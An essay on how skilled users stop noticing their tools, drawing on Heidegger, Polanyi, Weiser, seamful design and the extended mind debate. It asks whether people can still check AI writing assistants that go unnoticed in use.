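# AI assistants that go unnoticed in use, and whether their users can still check them

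## How a tool disappears from attention in skilled use

Transparency-in-use means that a person using a tool attends to the task and not to the tool. For example, a writer answering email with an AI assistant types half a sentence, the program shows the rest in grey, and she presses a key to accept it, already thinking about the next paragraph. An hour later, she might not be able to say which sentences she composed herself.

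Most users want this smoothness. But the grey text may contain a wrong date or a promise the user would not have made, and nobody catches either without looking. This raises the question of whether an assistant becomes harder to scrutinise because it goes unnoticed, where scrutinising means questioning an output, checking it against something else, and correcting it if it is wrong.

Between 1927 and 1966, long before AI assistants, three philosophers worked out how a tool disappears from a skilled user's attention, using a hammer, a cane and a stick as examples. Their work gives some support both to the view that users can still check a tool they have stopped noticing and to the view that they can't.

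### Heidegger's hammer

In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger discusses tools as part of asking what it is for anything to be. He thought that philosophers went astray by starting from objects that somebody merely looks at, described by their material, extension and place beside other objects. He proposed to start from the things people deal with all day, such as the latch they use to open a door. He calls these things "equipment" (*Zeug*, a collective noun something like "gear"), and his examples include ink-stand, pen, ink, paper, blotting pad, table, lamp and the room itself. Strictly, he holds, there is no such thing as *an* equipment, because a pen can be for writing only among ink, paper and the rest.

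Heidegger claims that someone who is hammering, without studying the hammer or needing a theory of it, understands what a hammer is better than someone who only looks at it. In his account, we encounter the hammer as equipment the more "we seize hold of it and use it" and the less we stare at it. He calls this way of being *readiness-to-hand*. To be fully ready-to-hand, he says, a tool must "withdraw" while the worker's concern goes to the product. The now-standard example of a carpenter, often attributed to Heidegger, comes from later retellings and does not appear in the sections quoted here, where the product is a shoe.

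The same hammer has *presence-at-hand* for somebody who just looks at it, as an object with a certain weight, shape and colour. According to Heidegger, looking at the hammer this way, however closely, never reveals its readiness-to-hand. He thinks using things involves a different kind of sight, which he calls "circumspection" (*Umsicht*), an eye for how things serve the job.

The *unready-to-hand* lies between these two. Here, people notice equipment again because something has gone wrong. A damaged tool becomes conspicuous. When the head of a hammer is loose, the worker notices how the hammer looks. When an article is missing, the remaining equipment becomes obtrusive, as when a sound hammer lies on the bench because there are no nails. Something neither broken nor missing can also be obstinate, Heidegger's term for things that stand in the way, such as yesterday's unfinished job covering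 the workbench. John Macquarrie and Edward Robinson point out in a translators' note to *Being and Time* that only the missing article reduces the remaining equipment to bare presence-at-hand. The user of a broken hammer still sees it as a hammer to repair.

Commentators call such cases breakdowns. *Some Terminology in Being and Time*, a glossary on a Georgetown University faculty page, defines conspicuousness as the mode of "equipmental breakdown" in which equipment malfunctions. "Breakdown" is a useful word for any disturbance in use that makes the user notice the tool again. Heidegger writes that when something proves unusable for a purpose, the purpose also becomes explicit, along with the whole "workshop" of connected things and tasks. The worker had all of this in view before, but without focusing on it.

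Heidegger says that people discover a tool is unusable by using it, not by "establishing its properties". So practised users already have one kind of check on a tool, which runs all the time without anyone having to decide to carry it out. This is the best reason in his account for thinking that a tool can go unnoticed without harm.

Users who rely on interruptions to reveal a tool's faults will miss the faults that don't interrupt their work. A carpenter feels a loose hammer head at the first blow, but a writer may not notice a wrong date in a fluent sentence until somebody turns up on the wrong day a week later. Heidegger does not consider tools that fail without interrupting the work, a problem that rarely arises with hammers. He was also describing experience rather than reporting an experiment, and researchers tested his claim in a laboratory only decades later.

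### The blind man's cane

A blind person who handles a cane with skill is not conscious of it, just as the worker is not conscious of the hammer. The example comes from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). Unlike the hammer, which is for changing things, the cane is partly for finding out about them, because the person uses it to locate things in space. In that respect, the philosopher Michael Wheeler argues in *The reappearing tool* (2018), the cane resembles a sense organ. When people hear, they ordinarily experience the world through their ears without experiencing the ears themselves, and the skilled cane user likewise experiences the world beyond the cane.

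In *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, Hadeel Naeem contrasts how a beginner and an expert use a cane. The beginner feels the cane press against the hand in a new way and infers that there must be a pavement. The expert perceives the pavement without making this inference, and so skips a step that the beginner could have questioned.

It is harder to check what a cane conveys than what a hammer has done. A worker can look at the nail to see whether it went in straight, without relying on the hammer. The cane user feels the kerb through the cane, so to check what it tells him he must use something else, such as his foot, his hand or a passer-by. An AI assistant that drafts a sentence is closer to the hammer, since the user can read the sentence on the screen. One that summarises a forty-page contract is closer to the cane, because the user learns about the contract through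 the summary and can check the summary only by opening the contract. The writer with her email is in the easier position, since she could read the sentence, but nothing prompted her to.

### Polanyi's two kinds of awareness

"Disappears" is a slightly misleading word, because a skilled user is still aware of the tool. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) distinguishes two ways of knowing a thing. In focal knowing, a person attends to the thing itself. In subsidiary knowing, a person relies on an awareness of it in order to attend to something else. Polanyi's examples are mostly physical. A rower pulling an oar feels the blade tearing the water, and someone opening the pages of a book with a paper-knife feels the edge cutting.

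Polanyi's fullest example is a blindfolded person feeling their way with a stick. The first time, they feel the stick jerk against their palm. With practice, they come to feel the tip knocking against objects instead. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) describes this as attending *from* the jerks *to* their meaning at the far end of the stick. The jerks still reach the hand, and the user still depends on them entirely. With a thick enough glove, they could no longer feel the objects at the tip. So a tool that users stop noticing keeps its full influence on what they perceive and do, which is a good part of the reason to worry about it.

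Polanyi argued in 1962 that a user cannot attend to a tool and rely on it at the same moment, and called the two kinds of knowing mutually exclusive. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball loses the stroke. Anyone who repeats the word "table" twenty times, attending to its sound and the movement of the lips, will find that it loses its meaning. Part of Polanyi's claim is true by definition, since a person who attended to a thing *exclusively in itself* could not also be relying on it for something further. The practical claim that looking at a tool spoils the performance is empirical, and could be true to a greater or lesser extent.

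Wheeler reports later evidence for the practical claim from sensory substitution research that goes back to Bach-y-Rita in the early 1970s. Blind volunteers wore a camera whose images drove an array of small vibrators on the back, abdomen or thigh. After a short period of adaptation, those who controlled the camera themselves could judge the number, relative size and position of distant objects, and they usually stopped feeling the vibrations. Some could deliberately turn their attention back to the vibrations, but they then stopped perceiving the objects. The findings about experience rest on what the volunteers said. Still, they fit Polanyi's account well, and they show that some users can return their attention to an unnoticed tool at will.

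By 1966 Polanyi was softening the strict version of his view. He writes that meaning is tenacious and that a shift of attention hardly ever destroys it completely. He adds that alternating between dwelling in a thing and stepping back from it can develop its meaning further. Four years earlier he had made a similar point about skill, that studying the separate movements impairs the performance while the study lasts but may be useful in training. On this account, a writer probably cannot compose a paragraph and check the assistant's share of it at the same time, but she can do the two in turn. Polanyi does not identify anything that would prompt her to check, however, and a sentence that reads well does not interrupt her the way a broken hammer would.

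Polanyi distinguishes marginal clues, which a person could observe directly if she wanted to, from subliminal ones, which nobody can experience directly. Tools are normally marginal, since the user of a stick can always turn her attention to it. The email writer can also notice, whenever she likes, that an assistant is running. But if the program doesn't mark the suggestions she has accepted, she may be unable to tell which words came from the assistant, even if she tries. She can still reread every sentence for errors, but that takes up much of the time the assistant saved.

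### Practice, degree and the user

Polanyi stresses that the stick comes to feel like part of the hand gradually, through intelligent practice, and his examples show how little instruction can do in place of practice. A person who puts on spectacles that swap left and right is helpless for days, although he knows he only has to reverse what he sees, and when he eventually sees normally he doesn't know how he does it. Cyclists do not learn to balance from the rule that the radius of the curve should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. A learner driver who has memorised a manual first carries out its instructions one by one, and over time the text moves to the back of his mind. An assistant may therefore be quite noticeable in its first week and hardly noticeable in its tenth, even if the software stays the same, and the user should not expect to feel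 this happening.

A tool can also disappear from attention by degrees. Heidegger says that the things involved in a piece of work remain discoverable "in varying degrees of explicitness", depending on how the work absorbs the worker. Polanyi says that subsidiary awareness is distinct from unconsciousness and ranges from full consciousness down to levels no one can reach. His example at the upper end is a skier racing down a slope, who is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body but cannot say by what principles he keeps his balance. At the lower end he cites experiments by the psychologist Ralph Hefferline and colleagues, whose subjects learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters detected the twitch by amplifying the muscle's electrical current a million times. So a yes-or-no question about whether our writer noticed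 the assistant is a poor one. She may know that it is on and see the grey text appear, yet never register that the date in it came from somewhere other than her own memory.

Transparency-in-use is a property of the relation between a user and a tool, so calling a product transparent in this sense is shorthand. Polanyi defines a tool as a thing somebody relies on to accomplish something else. The same cane can go unnoticed by an expert and still occupy a beginner's attention, and for Heidegger even the expert's hammer is a tool only in relation to the nails, the bench and the job. A designer can make it easier for an assistant to go unnoticed, but whether it does depends on who is using it, for what, and after how much practice.

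The shorthand is risky because "transparent" means nearly the opposite in ordinary speech. A tool is transparent in use when its user attends to the task rather than to the tool. It is transparent in the everyday sense when people can look into it and see how it works. Polanyi illustrates both senses with two people and a telescope. One looks through it, absorbed in the moons of Jupiter, while the other watches the telescope and observes the laws of optics. As Wheeler notes, either kind of transparency can occur without the other. A user may easily understand a device that is broken, or may have no idea how a smoothly working one operates.

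## Computers designed to go unnoticed, and the first objections

Heidegger and Polanyi described how skilled users stop noticing their tools, but neither gave toolmakers any advice. Some computer designers who read them in the 1980s and 1990s turned the description into a goal and reasoned that they should build computers that nobody notices. Within a few years other designers objected, mostly to what such computers would hide from their users.

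### How the description became a rule

Terry Winograd, an American computer scientist, and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean government minister, brought the idea of breakdown into computing with *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). They describe a person using a word processor, who thinks of words and sees them appear. The writer doesn't notice the keyboard, the screen or the software between them until something goes wrong, such as a letter failing to appear. The writer then notices the keyboard as an object with stuck keys. If the fault is in the software, the writer may have to learn that one part of the program handles the keyboard and another manages the screen.

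Winograd and Flores wanted people to be able to use a computer without noticing it, so that they could concentrate on their own work. Their example is someone who tries to send an email and gets an error message about a mailbox server reloading. The sender is dealing with people and messages, and should not have to think about servers, which are the engineers' concern. They would presumably have preferred a notice that the email had not been sent, with an offer to try again later. But they also thought breakdowns were useful, because people learn from them what their equipment and habits consist of. They asked designers to anticipate breakdowns and did not hope to eliminate them.

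Mark Weiser, who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), wanted computers to go unnoticed. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), he argued that the most profound technologies are those that disappear. His main example was writing, since people take in a street sign without consciously reading it. Users of personal computers in 1991, by contrast, had to deal with jargon unrelated to their tasks, and Weiser compared them to scribes who had to know as much about making ink as about writing. He cited Heidegger and Polanyi among his sources for the idea that people can focus on new goals only when they no longer have to think about their tools.

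Weiser planned to put hundreds of computers in every room, some the size of a sticky note, some the size of a page and some as big as a blackboard, all linked by a network. He called this ubiquitous computing. Having so many computers was another reason to make them invisible, since nobody can attend to hundreds of machines. In a talk to interface researchers, Weiser (1994) contrasted the mainframe, which many people shared, with a coming period when each person would have many computers, and added that "they had better be nearly invisible".

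Weiser used "invisible" in two senses. In the first, people stop noticing something through practice, as a practised reader stops noticing the letters on a sign but can still look at them at any time. In the second, a thing is built so that nobody can see it. He wrote that the chips in light switches and thermostats would be "invisible in fact as well as in metaphor". Neither kind of invisibility guarantees the other. A pen goes unnoticed in plain view, while people notice a hidden thermostat if it overheats the bedroom. The philosophers had described only the first kind, so a designer who reads them as a reason to hide components is going beyond what they said.

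Weiser saw surveillance as a danger of hidden computers. He warned that a single rogue device could record everything that happened in a room, and that hundreds of networked sensors could make earlier totalitarianism look like "sheerest anarchy". He proposed building in encryption from the start, which protects messages from outsiders but does not tell the people in the room which devices are listening. Elsewhere in the article, he says it may be impossible to find all the computers in a room, and he treats this as a difficulty for whoever installs new software.

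Two years later, in *The World is Not a Desktop*, Weiser (1993) put the rule most bluntly: "A good tool is an invisible tool." He meant one that does not intrude on the user's consciousness, such as eyeglasses or a blind man's cane. He granted that tools are invisible only in a context of use, and that his own fingers knew the commands of a text editor only after long practice. He used the rule to reject intelligent agents and computers that people talk to, because a computer he had to command, or have a relationship with, would take up too much of his attention. Weiser, the most quoted advocate of invisible computing, would probably have considered a chat assistant a bad tool, at least in the form he could imagine in 1993.

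### Calm technology and the information appliance

By 1996 Weiser had refined the goal. He and John Seely Brown, also of PARC, proposed that a technology should move easily between the centre of a person's attention and its periphery. Their paper *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* defines the periphery as what people "are attuned to without attending to explicitly". A driver attends to the road and not to the engine, but notices an odd engine noise at once.

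Weiser and Brown argue that putting things at the edge of attention lets people keep track of more, and that people can take control of a thing by bringing it back to the centre. One of their examples is a string that hung in a corridor at PARC and moved with the traffic on the computer network. Staff could see and hear it from many offices and soon stopped paying attention to it. Another is a window between an office and a hallway, through which the person inside can tell that a meeting is about to start. Weiser and Brown prefer this to an open-plan office, where a visitor standing at the desk compels attention. They insist that the individual, not the environment, must be in charge of what moves to the centre.

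Calm technology partly addresses the worry about unnoticed tools because it keeps a cue available to users. But the cue only helps if it changes when something goes wrong. An engine sounds different when it has a fault because the parts that do the work also make the noise. A sentence with a wrong date can read as fluently as a correct one, so its fluency doesn't alert the reader to the error.

Donald Norman, a psychologist who had worked at Apple, gave another reason for designing computers to go unnoticed in *The Invisible Computer* (1998). He thought the personal computer was difficult because it had to do everything for everybody. He compared it to a home motor that Sears sold in 1918, with attachments that turned it into a mixer, a fan or a drive for a sewing machine. Households now buy a mixer with the motor already inside. Norman wanted computing to change in the same way, into "information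 appliances" that each fit one activity, so that people would learn the activity rather than the machine. They would no longer have to study and maintain a general-purpose computer. An AI assistant that accepts any request in one text box fits this plan about as poorly as the personal computer did.

The goal spread in a simplified form. Wheeler observes that designers turned a description of skilled users' experience into a norm, and came to link "invisible" with "efficient" and "visible" with "cumbersome". In *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (2003), the computer scientists Matthew Chalmers and Ian MacColl found the norm in official language. They quote IBM's promise of devices that work together in "one seamless, integrated system", and similar phrases from an engineering magazine and a European Union research programme called the Disappearing Computer. These statements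 describe systems whose parts fit together without visible joins, which is different from Weiser's goal that people be able to forget the tool.

### The case for showing the joins

Chalmers and MacColl, at the University of Glasgow, used the word "seams" for places where a system's physical limits show, such as a sensor's error or a gap in wireless coverage, and places where different tools meet. A year earlier, in *Seamful ubiquity*, they and colleagues in their research network had questioned the accepted view that ubiquitous systems should be seamless. Seamful design deliberately shows users a system's seams so that they can work with them.

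They could cite Weiser in support. Chalmers and MacColl report that he thought seamlessness misguided because it makes everything the same, and that he spoke in his talks of "beautiful seams". At PARC he complained that integrating a paint program with a text editor usually meant forcing the user into one of them. He wanted to brush some letters in paint, run a search-and-replace on them, and then wash colour over the result. Each tool would keep its own character, and the user could still move easily between them.

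The mobile phone shows that a seamful design can be selective. It displays signal strength as a row of bars, so a caller knows to move nearer the window. It hides the handover from one mast to the next, which few people want to know about, though some phones could display the current cell for those who did. Chalmers and MacColl say that seamlessness is not always bad, and that consistent interaction may matter more in law, medicine or education.

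They learned what problems a hidden seam can cause from their own museum system, which let three people visit an exhibition in Glasgow together. One walked through the room with a handheld computer, one moved through a virtual-reality model of it, and one clicked on a web map. The software had exact positions for the two online visitors but had to estimate the position of the person in the room from ultrasonic signals. The estimates were within 0.52 metres half the time and within 1.83 metres 95 per cent of the time, yet the shared displays showed all three positions as equally definite. The person in the room seemed to jump by up to two metres, and the visitors sometimes could not tell what a companion was looking at. They sorted out some of the confusion by talking.

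Chalmers and MacColl concluded that they had been "excessively seamless", and that showing a patch or a spread of probability might have served the visitors better than showing a point. Their colleague Steve Benford gave them a list of policies for presenting uncertain information. A pessimistic system shows only information known to be correct, an optimistic one shows everything as if it were correct, a cautious one shows the uncertainty, and an opportunistic one uses it. The museum display was optimistic, as is an assistant that writes a doubtful date in the same grey type as a certain one.

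The Glasgow group tried out a cautious display in a survey tool for archaeologists. The tool ran on a handheld computer and showed an aerial photograph overlaid with a grid. Each square showed the strength of the wireless network, based on the latest readings taken there. A surveyor with finds to upload could see where the connection was strong and walk there, and could otherwise ignore the network.

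People do use such knowledge when they have it. In *Can You See Me Now?*, a chase game played over two days in Sheffield in 2001, three runners in the streets pursued 214 online players across a shared map. The runners' satellite positions were wrong by 12.4 metres on average and by as much as 106 metres, with the worst errors between tall buildings. On the first day the runners struggled to catch many players. The balance of the game changed on the second day, by which time the runners had worked out where the errors were. They waited for players to come into open spaces where the runners' positions updated quickly, a tactic one runner called an ambush.

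This is decent evidence that knowing a system's weak spots helps people use it, but weaker evidence for displaying them. The runners' map did not show the errors. The runners, who were professional performers, learned about them over hours of play, whereas the longest-surviving online player lasted 50 minutes. Designers soon tried building the seams in on purpose. *Seamful Design for Location-Based Mobile Games* (Broll and Benford, 2005) presents *Tycoon*, a trading game for phones that reveals and exploits the technology's limits. A device on a wireless network can measure its own signal, but a program that writes sentences has no equally direct way to check whether they are true.

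### Other objections from designers

Chalmers took the point further in 2004 with Areti Galani, who had studied how people visit museums together. They argued that everyday activity combines many media, and that people get used to the seams between them through use. Interaction can then feel seamless even though anyone who looks can still see the seams. If they are right, designers who want users to concentrate on the task do not have to hide the seams, because users will mostly stop noticing them with practice. Hiding them may gain little, and it stops users from examining them when they have a reason to.

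Jay David Bolter, a media theorist, and Diane Gromala, a designer and artist, came to the subject from art. In *Windows and Mirrors* (2003), they attack what they call the myth of transparency, the belief that an interface should always be a window that users look through. They draw on digital works from an exhibition in 2000, including *Text Rain*, in which visitors see themselves on a screen and catch falling letters with their arms and heads. Visitors look through the installation to the words while also watching it respond to their bodies. Bolter and Gromala think that a good interface moves between window and mirror. They argue that users who always look through an interface lose sight of how the medium shapes what it presents.

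In *Reflective Design* (2005), Phoebe Sengers and colleagues at Cornell University raise a more political concern. They argue that computing systems carry values that neither their designers nor their users have examined, and that designers should help both groups reflect on those values. A typical example would be a household device designed on the unstated assumption that chores should take as little time as possible. The Danish computer scientist Marianne Graves Petersen had argued in *Remarkable Computing* (2004) that unremarkable technology is too narrow an ideal for the home, which in several ways calls for technology people do remark on.

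These proposals would help our email writer with different problems. Reflective design might lead her to ask why the assistant makes her sound so agreeable, or whether she wants to answer every message within the minute, but it would not help her find the wrong date. A seamful assistant that marked the details it had guessed would give her a reason to check that date, if it could identify those details.

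### The same goal for AI assistants

Designers now apply Weiser's goal to AI. *The Ambient Revolution*, an essay from the design consultancy IDEO, extends calm technology to AI systems. It contrasts a buzzing phone and a beeping espresso machine with the heating, wireless network and electricity in the same café, all of which work "without demanding acknowledgment".

Companies that build assistants use similar language about products that remove different things. With the glasses Meta announced in September 2025, the wearer can read a message or consult the assistant on a small display in the lens instead of taking out a phone. Meta says this lets her stay in touch with her surroundings. Google's Magic Cue, released with the Pixel 10 phones in August 2025, removes the need to search. When a user calls an airline, the phone shows her flight details so that she doesn't have to look for them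 in her email.

Other products start work without a request from the user. OpenAI previewed a feature called Pulse in September 2025, in which ChatGPT does research overnight, guided by the user's past chats, her feedback and any calendar she has connected, and presents the results as a set of cards. In January 2025 LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions with tools), described what it calls ambient agents, which start work when an event occurs, such as an email arriving, rather than when somebody types an instruction. LangChain wants these agents to remain partly visible, and proposes that they notify the user, ask her questions and submit actions for her review.

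Taking away the user's request is a bigger change than taking away a device, which is close to what Weiser had in mind. A person who has asked a question has some idea of what a good answer would look like, and so can notice when the reply is about something else. LangChain's three occasions for coming back to the user resemble Weiser and Brown's movement from the edge of attention to the centre. But Weiser and Brown wanted the individual to control that movement, whereas here the software largely decides what to raise, under rules that somebody set earlier.

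### When a tool that works needs no inspection

The design rule assumes that a tool that works well needs no inspection. The philosopher Alva Noë, whom Wheeler quotes, applies the rule to doorknobs: "If you even notice the knob, it's potentially bad design." The assumption is nearly always safe for doorknobs, because the user can see at once, without relying on the knob, whether the door has opened, and a failure delays her by only a second or two.

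When those conditions don't hold, people do check. Someone leaving home for two weeks tugs at the front door, because a lock can feel shut without having caught. Weiser remarked that a typical car had 22 electric motors and that the driver would gain nothing by noticing when each one ran. That is true of the wiper motor, since the driver will find out in the first rain if it has failed. It is less true of the brakes, because a driver who waits for them to fail finds out too late. Drivers don't need to check the brakes themselves because mechanics inspect them on a schedule.

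A tool that produces claims can work smoothly for its user and still produce a false one. Weiser's own article describes appointment diaries that write themselves, using badges that track where people are. When several people are in one room, the diary records a meeting, and its subject is "most probably the files called up on that room's display screen". If somebody has left yesterday's files open, the diary will contain a false entry that looks exactly like the true ones.

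Chatbots produce such claims on nearly any subject. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report that one of them asked Google Search and ChatGPT in March 2023 when the Mona Lisa was painted. Google answered 1503, which they count as correct, and ChatGPT answered 1802. A current system is unlikely to get such an easy question wrong, but the example does not depend on how often errors occur. Both programs returned a year, so a person who did not already know the answer could not tell from using them which one was wrong. Heersmink and colleagues argue that smooth interaction and hidden workings together make it hard for people to match their trust to the system's reliability.

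Weiser's admirers can fairly reply that writing also conveys claims, and that people can question those claims without noticing the medium. A reader can doubt a street sign even if she no longer notices its letters. But she can also check the sign against the street, and she knows that other people put it there. An email writer who accepts the grey text sees it as her own sentence, in her draft and above her name.

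## Whether a tool must go unnoticed to count as part of the mind

The email writer takes the assistant's sentence for her own. Some philosophers think a tool can belong to its user in a much stronger sense. Their view, the extended mind thesis, is that things outside the body can literally be parts of a person's mind. Several defenders of the thesis add that a tool qualifies only while it is in transparent use, that is, while its user doesn't notice it. If they are right, an assistant stops being part of a person's mind when she stops to inspect it, at least until she has finished.

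### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts from the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps at the bottom of the screen. The player can rotate a shape mentally or press a button to rotate it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds mentally and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Players often press it to find out whether a shape would fit, not only to position it.

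Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They think the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking, and the button does the same work. They conclude that a process outside the head is thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head, a rule known as the parity principle.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, since the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook.

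They also describe Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and in their view he believes the museum is there. So if a tool is part of someone's mind, an error in it can be that person's own false belief, not just bad information from outside.

Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

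- Otto rarely acts on a matter the notebook covers without consulting it.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- When he finds an entry, he automatically endorses it, which means that he accepts it as true without stopping to question it.
- The entry is there because he consciously accepted it at some point in the past.

"The Extended Mind", by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, counts the entries in a man's notebook as beliefs because he consults it regularly, can easily get at the information, automatically endorses what he reads there, and consciously endorsed it at some point in the past. The paper treats the first three features as crucial but leaves the fourth open, because people may pick up beliefs subliminally. Automatic endorsement is the hardest of these features to reconcile with scrutiny, since a person who endorses an entry automatically doesn't question it.

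The email writer's assistant could meet the first three conditions if she always has it on and accepts its text without questioning it. It would usually fail the fourth, because the program composes the sentence on the spot. Otto relies on the judgement he made when he wrote an entry down, but the writer has made no earlier judgement about the date in the grey text. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers doubted that the internet would qualify as part of anyone's mind unless the person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, though that much reliance is no longer unusual.

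Opponents of the thesis agree that people depend heavily on tools, but they hold that cognition is *embedded*, meaning that thinking happens inside the person with help from things outside. Wheeler explains the difference with a lost phone. If the phone is part of its owner's memory, losing it is like losing some of her neurons. If it only helps her reach numbers she never memorised, losing it may distress her, but her mind is intact. She can't ring her sister in either case, so this alone doesn't show which description is right. One opponent, Robert Rupert, argues that theories of the mind should be based on the stable set of components that a person brings to every task, and that these all turn out to be in the body.

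### Why going unnoticed came to seem necessary

Clark and Chalmers did not require Otto's notebook to go unnoticed. Otto sees a page when he retrieves the address and Inga does not, but Clark and Chalmers asked why this difference in experience should affect whether something is a belief. The cyborg in the *Terminator* films recalls information by seeing it displayed in front of him, and they would still call that remembering.

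Clark gave transparency a larger role in his later work. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), he contrasted transparent technologies, which suit a person's life and abilities so well that they are almost invisible in use, with opaque ones, which keep causing the user difficulty. He thought transparent technologies were better candidates for being part of the mind.

Clark also used transparency to answer an objection called the Otto two-step. According to the objection, Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and he believes nothing about 53rd Street until he looks. Clark replied in 2005 that Otto consults the notebook automatically and without deliberation, as Inga consults her memory. If Otto doesn't think about the notebook, there is less reason to describe him as acting on a belief about it.

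Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022) point out in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind* that Clark did not make transparency a requirement. In 2008 he called experience "no more than a clue", and denied that he was inferring how extended people are from how extended they feel. But Evan Thompson and Mog Stapleton wrote in 2009 that anything outside the body must "function transparently" in the body's dealings with its surroundings to count as part of the cognitive system.

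Julian Hauser and Naeem argue that a tool must go unnoticed to count as part of a person's mind, because only things on her side of the line between her and the world can be part of it. Their example is a camera that drives a touch display on the forehead, much like the devices Bach-y-Rita's blind volunteers wore. A beginner perceives the display as another object in the world, and has to work out from the pattern on her skin that there is a chair in front of her. Once she simply perceives the chair, the display is on her side of the line, among the things she perceives *with*, like her ears and hands.

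Hauser and Naeem borrow their explanation of this change from Rick Grush and Alison Springle, who think that perception depends on internal models linking nerve signals to their causes. A beginner's model links the signals only to the display, while an experienced user's model links them directly to the chair. This plausibly explains why practice changes what people perceive, but it doesn't show that the boundary they experience is also the boundary of their mental machinery, an inference Clark declined to make in 2008.

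Carter, Clark and Palermos (2018) state the requirement most boldly in *New humans?*, a paper that asks whether technology can extend what people know. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, they say that mind-extending tools should normally "by-pass the epistemic gatekeepers of deliberate, conscious, slow, careful, agentive attention". They compare the best tools to guests who join a party without anyone asking for their invitation. But if tools skip this scrutiny, people will also accept some that they should have rejected.

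Clark (2015) had already presented this difficulty as a dilemma in *What "extended me" knows*. The more something looks like part of the mind, the less it looks like an object that a person could use with skill and judgement. This matters for knowledge because some philosophers hold that a person can gain knowledge through a device only if they are aware that it is reliable. But the more Otto thinks about his notebook's reliability, the less the notebook resembles ordinary memory, whose reliability people seldom examine.

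Clark's solution is that much checking is unconscious. He relies on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and responds to mismatches. Facchin, in *Phenomenal transparency, Cognitive extension, and Predictive processing*, explains that the brain gives more weight to mismatches it expects to be informative, much as people change their behavior after criticism from a source they trust. This mechanism might well alert someone to a cane that has come loose. It would probably not help with the wrong date in the email, because a reader with no expectation about the date would not experience a mismatch.

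### Burdened bodies, visible brains and falling shapes

Facchin noticed that this theory conflicts with the transparency requirement. On Clark's account, the brain recruits an outside tool because it expects precise information from it. In predictive processing, paying attention to something means expecting precise information from it, so people would be paying attention to the tools that extend their minds. Facchin resolves the conflict by dropping the requirement, for reasons that do not depend on predictive processing.

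His main argument against the requirement uses the parity principle, which says that inner and outer things deserve equal treatment. Things inside a person can be parts of her mind even when she notices them, so outer things can be too. Defenders of the extended mind have relied on equal treatment since the Tetris example, so they are likely to look for a fault in the claim about inner things instead.

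Gloria Andrada, one of the philosophers who wrote with Smart, supports that premise with the human body, the standard example of something people use without noticing it. Hauser and Naeem report her argument that many women who grow up in societies with patriarchal values experience their own bodies as a burden. Such a woman is conscious of her body as an object, and unlike a broken hammer, it may stay conspicuous to her for years. Yet nobody would conclude that it had stopped being part of her.

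Facchin's own case is a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The Pentagon asks Dennett to recover a buried warhead whose radiation harms only nerve tissue, so surgeons move his brain to a vat and connect it to his body by radio. If he then looks at the vat, he sees his brain as plainly as he sees the furniture, while he is still thinking with it. Neurofeedback, in which people watch a display of their own brain activity, is a real case of the same kind. Wheeler had already suggested an answer, which is that the person experiences the world through her brain as usual, and that world happens to include her brain.

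Facchin also uses Tetris, this time as an example of a tool *outside* the body. The turning shapes are supposed to be a standard example of thinking that extends beyond the head, yet the player watches them closely. If the example is sound, something can be part of a person's thinking while it has her full attention.

Smart and colleagues go further and deny that facts about experience could settle what a mind consists of. Engineers can establish that a piston is part of what drives a car without asking how anyone experiences it. If a mind is also a mechanism, the same sort of investigation should identify its parts. Some researchers have proposed that spiders have extended cognition, though nobody knows what a spider experiences, if anything. Smart and colleagues also imagine Otto as a philosophical zombie, who behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, and argue that his notebook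 would explain where he walks just as well as it does for an Otto who has them.

The zombie example won't persuade anyone who thinks that beliefs require experiences. But Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto has a belief because of what his notebook does for him, so people who accept their argument can't easily object to the example.

Smart and colleagues also explain why the requirement seemed right. If a pen breaks while someone is doing long multiplication on paper, she notices it, and it stops being part of the calculation. Supporters of the requirement say that the pen stops being part of her mind because she has noticed it. Smart and colleagues reply that it does so because it no longer writes, which is also why she notices it.

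People judge skill in a similar way. They say that someone who works fluently with pen and paper can do long multiplication, but if she fumbles with a device, they wonder whether she can use it. On this view, a mind extends when someone has an ability or belief of her own that depends on things outside her body when she exercises it. Fluency leads people to credit her with the ability, and fluent users usually don't notice their tools. Transparency therefore tends to be present in these cases, but it isn't what makes them cases of extension.

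### Hauser and Naeem's reply

Hauser and Naeem answered the critics in a paper posted in 2024. They think the critics wrongly assume that a tool is transparent whenever its user isn't conscious of it, and that nobody can use a tool transparently while noticing it. Hauser and Naeem look instead at how the person uses the tool. Her use is opaque if she has to attend to the tool to get the task done. If she happens to be aware of it but doesn't need that awareness to use it, her use is still transparent.

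Hauser and Naeem use a pocket calculator to explain what it means to attend to a tool. A practised user who wants the sum of two numbers gets it without thinking about the buttons or the screen. A beginner who wants the same sum must also think about finding the right keys, pressing them and reading the display. In their terms, the practised user attends to the *content* of a representation, here the sum, while the beginner must also attend to its *vehicle*, the physical device that carries the content. They add that a calculator differs from a cane because its user does not perceive anything beyond it. In their view, when she becomes skilled, the boundary between her and the calculator disappears and no new one forms further out, because the whole calculation now takes place within her own thinking.

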